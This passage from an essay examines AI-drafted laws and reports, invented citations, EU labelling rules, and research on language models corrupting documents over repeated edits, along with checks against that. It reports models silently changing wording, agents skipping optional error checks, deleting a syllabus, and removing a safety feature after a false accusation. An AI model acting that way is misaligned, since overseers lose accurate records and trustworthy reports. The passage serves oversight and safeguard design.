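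Several committees vetted the text and the 36-member council passed it unanimously, according to Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT*. The law took effect on 23 November, and six days later Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fox News, that if he had said so earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote".

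The ordinance binds the water department because the council voted for it and the mayor approved it. Little evidence supports it, but who should pay for a stolen meter is mostly a political choice that doesn't need much. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the text also included suggestions from ChatGPT, which complicates this account.

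### Two reports with invented references

The "Make America Healthy Again" report, a US government assessment of chronic disease in children, cited over 500 studies, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies*. On 29 May 2025 the news outlet NOTUS reported that at least seven of them appeared not to exist, but PolitiFact says that four of the seven had invented titles and that the report misrepresented the findings of the other three. The White House blamed formatting and did not say whether anybody had used AI. The evidence of AI use is indirect and includes "AI chatbot fingerprints" that officials spent the night removing, according to a Washington Post story cited by NOTUS. It is unclear who, if anyone, had checked the references before publication.

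Within hours the White House had replaced all seven references, five with completely different ones. It had marked its corrections in the text earlier that week, but it now stopped doing so and removed the earlier notes. Dyer (2025), in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, writes that new errors appeared, and that several researchers whose studies did exist said their work didn't support the report's conclusions. The first version disappeared from its original address, but a web archive kept a copy.

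If officials replace the study cited for a sentence and leave the sentence unchanged, the sentence probably didn't come from either study. People often write down what they already believe and look for a reference afterwards. The sentence may still be true and the new reference may be a good one, but the reference was added later as support, so a provenance record shouldn't present it as the source.

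Deloitte's report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is better documented, because freedom of information requests released the correspondence. The report reviewed the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare, such as pauses in their payments. It cost A$440,000 and is dated 4 July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed errors in it. The report cited two books that the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote. According to a journalist's query in DEWR's files, it also quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

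Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. Just before issuing the report, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool to shorten an existing summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. They reviewed the output but missed some of the errors. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587 according to DEWR.

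DEWR had also looked at the footnotes, and three days before delivery an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. After the errors became public, DEWR went through the footnotes again and marked each "accurate" or "review required". Its notes mostly cover whether the source exists and whether the author and date are right. These checks can catch an invented book, but a source can pass them without supporting the sentence that cites it. The report cited one real article under the wrong title. According to another query that DEWR released, Deloitte had cited it for a point about software design, but the article argues against overly strict welfare conditions.

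The second version, dated 26 September, removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and had a rewritten reference list, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). The web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) called this "a small number of corrections". The new version also disclosed the use of AI, but Deloitte's letter about the changes mentions only the code-analysis tool. The correspondence links the errors to the citation and summary work instead. Rudge read the disclosure as a confession that AI had done the core analysis, a natural conclusion for someone who hadn't seen the letters.

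Two academics then complained that the corrected report cited their work where it had little or no relevance (Karp, 2025, *Deloitte AI Scandal*). A third version replaced the second on 3 February 2026, and DEWR's page now lists only the third. Deloitte had sent the department marked-up copies showing the September changes, but with the subject line "Not for distribution". So outsiders can compare the versions only if somebody saved the earlier ones.

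Deloitte and DEWR maintain that the recommendations stand, while Rudge says nobody can trust them. Both may be partly right. The findings about the software seem to rest mainly on code, internal documents and interviews, so an invented law book doesn't affect them. The legal passages are weaker, and someone would have to argue them again from real sources. In November 2025 Deloitte faced similar allegations about a report for a Canadian province (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

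### A valid rule with an invented reason

Suppose the human resources department from the travel example uses a model to draft version 3 of its policy. Clause 4 now allows 45 days, "because a 2025 audit found that late claims cost the company €200,000 a year". The director signs the new version, but no such audit took place.

Employees now have 45 days, because the director's signature makes the clause binding. An assistant asked about the limit should answer "45 days". If asked for the reason, it should say that the policy cites an audit but nobody has found one. The provenance record should list the director's approval and the claimed audit separately, and the audit shouldn't count as a source until someone has seen it.

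A rule's validity sometimes depends on its reasons. A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its decision, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary. A court could therefore strike down a federal road safety regulation because it relied on invented evidence, though an ordinance about water meters would probably survive the same flaw. An assistant that can't trace the evidence behind a regulation may miss a sign that it is vulnerable in court.

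### Does the separation still work?

An archive that keeps documents unchanged will also keep any invented references in them, and an assistant that quotes such a document accurately can repeat the invention. But archives have always held documents with mistakes, including ones made by people. DEWR's check of the Deloitte report also found two authors with their first names swapped and a report credited to the wrong Senate committee, which are errors a person could make. Removing the faulty version would only make it harder to find out what readers had relied on.

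Still, readers can usually find the real source despite a misspelt name, which they can't do if the book was invented. The interpretation layer should therefore check whether each source cited in a document exists, is cited with the right details and supports the text, and record the results without changing the stored file. As with the leaflets, "not found" has to remain a weaker finding than "doesn't exist". For example, DEWR's checkers couldn't find a government factsheet from 2020, but it may have gone offline.

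AI drafting may also make it harder to establish a law's purpose. Judges sometimes read drafts and debates to learn what legislators wanted an unclear law to achieve, and a draft that a model wrote in 15 seconds seems to offer little evidence of that. But legislators have long relied on staff, copied laws from elsewhere and accepted wording from lobbyists, so evidence of their purpose already has to come largely from the debates and the text they voted for. Rosário's prompt is, if anything, unusually clear evidence of what he wanted. The problem is more serious for anything ChatGPT added that the prompt didn't request. The council adopted those additions, but the prompt gives no reason for them, and asking ChatGPT today would produce a new explanation rather than a record of the original one.

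The objection about using one model both to draft and to interpret is harder to answer. Suppose the same model runs the assistant and drafted clause 4, including the phrase "within 45 days of the end of the journey". An employee lands in Paris late on 1 June, sleeps at an airport hotel and gets home on 2 June. The model may always count from the flight's arrival on 1 June, because whatever led it to choose the phrase also affects how it interprets it. The model would probably find no ambiguity if the company asked it to review the draft, and nobody would notice the problem until an employee missed the deadline by a day.

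Human departments have this problem too, since they often interpret rules they wrote. The drafter's reading has no special authority in either case. But a single model could draft and explain rules for thousands of organisations and repeat the same oversight in all of them.

Suppose 10 of the 100 clauses in a policy each contain one mistake. If an independent reader checks the policy and misses a fifth of the mistakes, two remain. If the model that drafted the policy checks it and misses four fifths, eight remain, even though the company appears to have done the same check. A second model helps only if it catches mistakes that the drafting model misses. Designers could measure how often models miss the same mistakes by testing them on clauses that people have found to be faulty.

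The last difficulty is that curators, who already need years for a modest collection of leaflets, couldn't keep up with proposed rules drafted in minutes. ProPublica reported, based on records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A demonstration in December 2025 showed that Gemini could produce a proposed rule in minutes, though often without legally required text, according to Auto Connected Car News' *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026). Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* quotes the department's top lawyer as saying that the department doesn't need "the perfect rule" and wants "good enough".

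Curators wouldn't have to read every draft, however. An archive can store drafts unread and send curators only the texts that somebody has adopted. Comments and legal review for a US regulation usually take months, which gives curators time to read. This works only while adoption remains slow and careful. If officials start approving rules faster than they can read them, hiring more curators won't help, because the rules will take effect before anybody has understood them.

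### Keeping a record of the drafting

Many of the open questions about the Deloitte report concern what the AI tools were given and what they produced. According to Deloitte, staff gave a tool the full source list and the draft citations and told it to complete the citations in a given style. If someone had kept the input and the output, comparing them would show in minutes whether the tool added the two invented books or they were already in the draft.

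| What to keep | What it could settle about the Deloitte report |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Whether anybody asked the tool to supply missing references |
| The files supplied | Whether the invented books were already in the draft |
| The unedited output | Which references the tool added or changed |
| The model, its version and the time | Which other reports might contain the same kind of error |
| Human edits and approvals | Who checked the judge's words, and against which document |

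The producer could send these records to the archive with the document, in the OAIS submission package. According to the law firm PLMJ, an EU code of practice on AI-generated content already recommends recording the system, its provider, the time, the model version and the type of operation, where technically feasible. That information would identify the tool but would not show what staff gave it or what they changed afterwards.

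The archive needs to keep the output because the same prompt may produce different text later, and companies retire old models. Even a complete record, like a log of retrieved passages, can't show which file shaped a sentence. The record may also contain confidential material, such as the interviews Deloitte keeps on file, so some readers should see only that it exists. Staff should make the record at the time. Deloitte wrote in September 2025 that it had told DEWR the cause of the errors, but DEWR replied that nobody had ever mentioned AI as the cause. A log from July would be better evidence than either letter.

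### What Article 50 requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label AI-written or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. These matters include public administration, health and consumer safety, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

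The European Commission (2026) explains the duty in non-binding guidelines. It is a little unclear whether these have been formally adopted. Under the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), formal adoption had to wait until every language version was ready. The page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) describes them as adopted, but offers them in every official EU language except Romanian.

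Internal company documents and chatbot summaries that only the person who asked can see don't count as published. The travel assistant's answers therefore don't need the label required for public-interest text, although a separate rule requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. A public website with AI-written summaries of new laws would need labels unless it qualified for the human-review exception.

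That exception has two conditions. People with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, or a responsible editor must control it. A person or organisation must also hold legal responsibility for publishing it. The review must include fact-checking. A spell-check, a quick approval, or a review by another AI system followed by a superficial human check is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the final approval, the exception no longer applies. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, organisations that sign the code of practice also need documented workflows to rely on the exception.

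If Deloitte's report had appeared in the EU this autumn, much would depend on when people reviewed it. Staff ran the citations through AI at the end. Adding a book that doesn't exist would change the substance of a report, even if it happened during formatting. Deloitte says people reviewed the output afterwards, but a regulator might reasonably doubt that this review included proper fact-checking, since it missed several invented sources.

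The Porto Alegre ordinance might not have needed a label even if the law had applied there and a regulator had treated an ordinance as text that informs the public. Several committees had vetted it, and the council could have taken responsibility for publishing it. The guidelines don't require reviewers to know that AI wrote the text.

A missing label is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote a document. Officials are most likely to have reviewed the texts with the most authority, such as laws and formal guidance, so these may rarely carry a label. The code also asks AI providers to add hidden watermarks to their output, but these won't help identify short AI-drafted provisions because the code exempts texts of less than about 150 words. A new version of clause 4 would be far shorter than that, so an archivist would have to ask the human resources department whether AI had drafted it.

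## Documents that AI edits many times

Organisations keep revising their rules for years after adopting them, and a language model that does the editing can add a new error each time. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how these errors add up. Over 20 edits, the best of the 19 models they tested lost about a fifth of a document's content, and 11 models lost more than half. Newer models probably do better, and the test documents were not rules. But changing one word can change what a rule means, and even if an archive keeps every version, somebody has to compare them to find the change.

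### Editing a document and changing it back

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark has 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't need. The second task in each pair reverses the first. In one environment, a model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the split, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order.

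A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage without preparing a correct answer for every task. The model starts each new pair of edits with the document it returned from the previous pair, and ten pairs make 20 edits.

The reconstruction score measures how much of the original content remains, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each field, a program splits the document into parts and compares them with those of the original. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Suppose a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with 800 g of butter instead of 200 g. If a wrong amount counted the same as a missing ingredient, the score would be 100 × (0.4 × 9/10 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 96. The actual scoring is more detailed and ignores harmless differences, so "0.2 kg" of butter would not lower the score.

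### What happened over 20 edits

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Prediction for 20 from the first 2 | Runs with a sudden large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 | 55% |

These three models lost about 25% on average. Gemini's loss slowed over time, from 13.4 points in the first ten edits to 5.7 in the last ten. Its final score is equivalent to a steady loss of about 1% per edit (0.9895²⁰ ≈ 0.809). It lost 3.2% in the first two edits, and at that rate it would have ended at about 72 (0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72).

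A document can keep losing content even after many edits. When Laban and colleagues extended the main test to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7 and the documents were still losing content. Most environments had fewer than ten pairs of tasks, so the tasks began to repeat, and repeated tasks do less damage. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1 when it did the same pair ten times and at 66.9 when the pairs varied. A company is more likely to make a different change each time.

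The steady 1% is also only an average. Most of the damage came from sudden losses of at least 10 points in a single pair of edits. Gemini had no such loss in 62% of its runs. In the other 38%, these losses totalled about 50 points per run, while smaller errors accounted for only about 3 points per run overall. Finding nothing wrong in the first five revisions of a policy therefore gives little assurance about the sixth.

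The leading models also tended to distort content rather than delete it. Deletions accounted for only 22% to 27% of the loss for the two Claude models in the test. A missing page is easier to notice than a wrong number on an otherwise normal page.

### Would better tools have helped?

Four OpenAI models also did the test with basic tools, and all four did worse, by 3 to 9 points. The tools let them read, write and delete files and run Python code, but included no command to replace a single passage. A model could write a short program to do that, but GPT 5.4 ran code for only 45% of its file changes and otherwise mostly wrote out whole files. A model that writes out a whole file can alter sentences it has no reason to touch. The result therefore provides little evidence about an editing program that can change one clause without rewriting the rest of the file.

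Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers' reply to discussion of their paper, similarly describes the benchmark as a stress test and the tools as unrepresentative of commercial systems, which can add checks and specialised software. This is plausible, but the reply gives no measurements of such systems.

### How much of this applies to rules

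The fields that Laban and colleagues discuss do not include legislation, regulation or company policy. They looked for fields with their own file formats and excluded "generic office documents", a category that includes most policies. The closest field they discuss may be recipes, which also contain instructions and quantities.

Some of the results suggest that rules would be difficult for AI to edit. GPT 5.2 did somewhat worse on ordinary prose than on repetitive, structured text, and rules are mostly prose. GPT 5.4 did worse on longer documents, scoring 91.4 after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. A short travel policy would be at the easier end of this range, but many statutes are longer than any document in the test.

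Most revisions are simpler than splitting a ledger and putting it back together. Changing "30 days" to "60 days" affects one sentence, and the models did better on local changes to wording than on tasks that reorganised a document. The losses are probably a better guide to merging five policies into one handbook than to making an ordinary amendment.

Errors are also easier to identify after a round trip than after a real revision. The final document should match the original, so every difference is an error. A real revision is meant to change the document, so somebody has to separate the changes the organisation wanted from the ones it didn't.

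Newer models have replaced all three leaders in the table. OpenAI's models had already risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. But later tests still found unwanted changes. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), a test on faulty computer programs, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting repaired 82% of the programs at the first attempt, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight AI systems that edit Microsoft Word files. Many had trouble with single operations, and even the best scored lower when a task combined several.

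### From "must" to "should"

Suppose the human resources department asks a model to tidy the layout of version 2 of its travel policy. Clause 4 reads, "Employees must submit travel claims within 60 days of their return." The model tidies the layout but also changes "must" to "should". Nobody notices, and the department files the document as version 3.

An employee who came home on 1 October asks on 15 December whether she can still claim. Under version 2 the deadline was 30 November, so the answer would be no unless she was on sick leave that day. The new text passes through the three layers like this:

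| Layer | What it does with version 3 | Why nothing looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Stores the file beside version 2 and computes a checksum | The file still matches its checksum |
| Interpretation | Records clause 4 as a recommendation, with an anchor and the exact words | A curator opens clause 4 and finds those words |
| Presentation | Tells her that the policy recommends claiming within 60 days but doesn't rule out a later claim | The answer agrees with the approved reading and links to the right clause |

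If only the presentation layer had softened "must", a reader could have caught the error by following the anchor. Here, the anchor leads to an altered passage that supports the answer. The checksum also validates the altered file, just as it would the correct one. Digital signatures have the same limit. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that signing a user's requirements protected them as they passed between AI agents, but also protected requirements that an agent had recorded wrongly before signing.

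Marking old answers as stale might not help either, because a reviewer who checked them only against version 3 would change the right answers to match the wrong word in that version.

Whether the employee received the wrong answer depends on whether the company adopted version 3. If the director signed it, "should" is probably now the company's rule, although nobody decided to change it. If the department filed it without a signature because it expected only layout changes, "must" still applies and the assistant is using a text that nobody adopted. The archive therefore needs to record who adopted each version and when, and to treat any version without that record as a draft.

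A more dramatic failure can be easier to repair because people notice it. The Tom's Hardware headline *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a loss the professor could hardly miss. If an archive had held a copy, the professor would have known to ask for it. The human resources department does have a good copy, in version 2, but has no reason to open it.

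A high reconstruction score wouldn't rule out this kind of error. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" in a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. A 600-word policy with one wrong word would still score 99.8 if every word counted equally. A test for rules would need to give much more weight to words such as "must", "not" and "unless".

### Limiting what the model can edit

The department could prevent the change to clause 4 by allowing the model to change only the layout. More generally, it could specify which passages a model may edit and have ordinary software reject any other change.

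*RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for documents in LaTeX, a typesetting format. Before an edit, one language model turns the user's request into a "contract" and another reviews it. The contract specifies the version to edit, the files the model may change, how many lines may change, and the fragments it must keep. For a request to change a paper's title, it might allow two changed lines and protect the author's name and the section labels. The model then prepares its edit, and ordinary software checks the result against the contract. The software saves only the exact text it has checked, and only if nobody has changed the document in the meantime.

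To test the system, Chen and colleagues planted faults, such as an unauthorised deletion, after the edit but before saving. They used three small models and compared several methods on the same 30 tasks.

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the whole file, with safety checks | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Ordinary patches, without a contract | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patches tied to the file's current content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
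| Merging with Git, a standard version-control program | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract from one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git merged the text without a conflict in 176 of its 180 trials, yet 123 faults got through. Git checks whether two sets of changes conflict, which is useful when colleagues edit the same file, but not whether anyone authorised the changes. The second model's review removed some unnecessary restrictions from the contracts but did not increase the number of completed tasks.

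Because the researchers planted the faults, these results show that software can enforce limits, but not how often models break them by accident. The limits also do not prevent every mistake inside the permitted passage. In another trial, a model was supposed to change a heading but changed the same phrase in a hidden comment. The software accepted the edit because it stayed within the contract. Likewise, a model with permission to change "30" to "60" in clause 4 could also change "must" to "should", unless the contract protected the words around the number.

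### Comparing the draft with the last adopted text

Software can compare two versions of a policy and highlight the changed word in less than a second, but the choice of versions matters. If the department makes eight drafts and a reviewer misses an error introduced in the third, comparing the fourth draft with the third won't show the error, because both contain it. Comparing each draft with the last adopted text will show it every time until the director signs.

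After that, the faulty text becomes the last adopted version. The department should therefore sometimes compare the current policy with much older versions and look for a recorded decision behind each difference. If it finds no decision to replace "must" with "should", it has found the error.

Comparison works best when the model's edits are limited, because the reviewer has fewer changes to check. If the model also polishes forty other sentences, the reviewer has to find one important changed word among dozens of harmless edits.

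The comparison should also run automatically. *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents wrote research papers and a check recalculated their numbers. When the agents could choose whether to use the check, Claude Sonnet left about half of the planted errors in place, Haiku about one in seven and Opus none. When the check ran automatically, no planted errors remained. Comparing two texts is a different task, but there is no reason to let the editing model decide whether to do it.

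### Approving each change

A comparison only lists the differences, so a reviewer still has to decide which ones to accept. For each change, the reviewer should see the old words, the new words and the request that led to the change. A request to "tidy the layout" doesn't justify replacing "must" with "should", so the reviewer could reject that change without knowing anything about travel claims.

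Reviewers get tired and may give the fortieth change less attention than the first. Software could list changes to numbers, dates and words of obligation first. It should still show the rest, because moving a comma or replacing "and" with "or" can also alter a rule.

Approval can also catch an error that someone asked for. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests whether AI agents damage correct work after a false accusation. In one case, an agent had built a safety feature that stopped a program from contacting a delivery company after three failed attempts. A colleague then wrongly blamed the feature for a problem and mentioned an earlier incident that did not appear in the project's history. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the code and history and kept the feature, while Qwen-3.5-Flash accepted the accusation and removed the feature.

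The same could happen if a manager wrongly told the model that the sick-leave exception in clause 9 was left over from an old draft. A rule limiting the model to requested changes would let it delete the clause, and a comparison would show the deletion but not that the reason for it was false. The reviewer would have to check the manager's claim against the earlier versions.

### Asking questions with known answers

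Programmers often rerun old tests after changing their software to check whether anything has broken. The human resources department could do the same with questions about its policy, such as whether an employee who returned on 1 October can claim on 15 December. Under version 2, the expected answer is no, with an exception for sick leave. If the assistant's answer is now that a late claim may be possible, somebody should find out why.

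These questions can reveal problems that a list of changes doesn't. Suppose the department correctly extends the limit in clause 4 but forgets to update an annex, which still gives the limit as 30 days. The list won't include the annex because it hasn't changed, but a question about the claim form could reveal the contradiction.

| Method | "Must" changes during a layout job | "Must" changes while the model edits the time limit | The annex keeps the old limit |
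|---|---|---|---|
| Limited editing | Prevents it | Prevents it only if the contract protects the word | Misses it |
| Comparison with the adopted text | Shows it | Shows it | Misses it |
| Approval of each change | Stops it if the reviewer notices | Stops it if the reviewer notices | Misses it unless the reviewer reads the annex |
| Questions with known answers | May reveal it if a question covers clause 4 | May reveal it if a question covers clause 4 | May reveal it if a question covers the annex |

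An automatic comparison followed by a person's approval is the best first check for the one-word change, because it needs no special software and doesn't rely on anyone predicting the error. The questions are a useful addition, but they cover only what somebody thought to ask. If a policy contains 100 duties and the questions test 40, an error in one of the other 60 will probably go unnoticed. The assistant may also give the expected answer for the wrong reason, for example by treating "should" as a strict deadline.

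Checks can also raise false alarms. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a benchmark for editing office documents, includes a case where an automatic check rejected the exact approved figure because the check required a rounded one. Another check rejected a correctly stated exclusion because it lacked a particular phrase. A failed question is therefore a reason to read the policy, but it does not prove that the policy is wrong.

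The expected answers should come from a person who has read the adopted text. If the model that edits the policy also updates the answers, it can change "must" to "should" in the policy and "no" to "yes" in the answers, and the test will still pass. When the company does change a deadline, the person who approves the new clause should approve the new answers at the same time.
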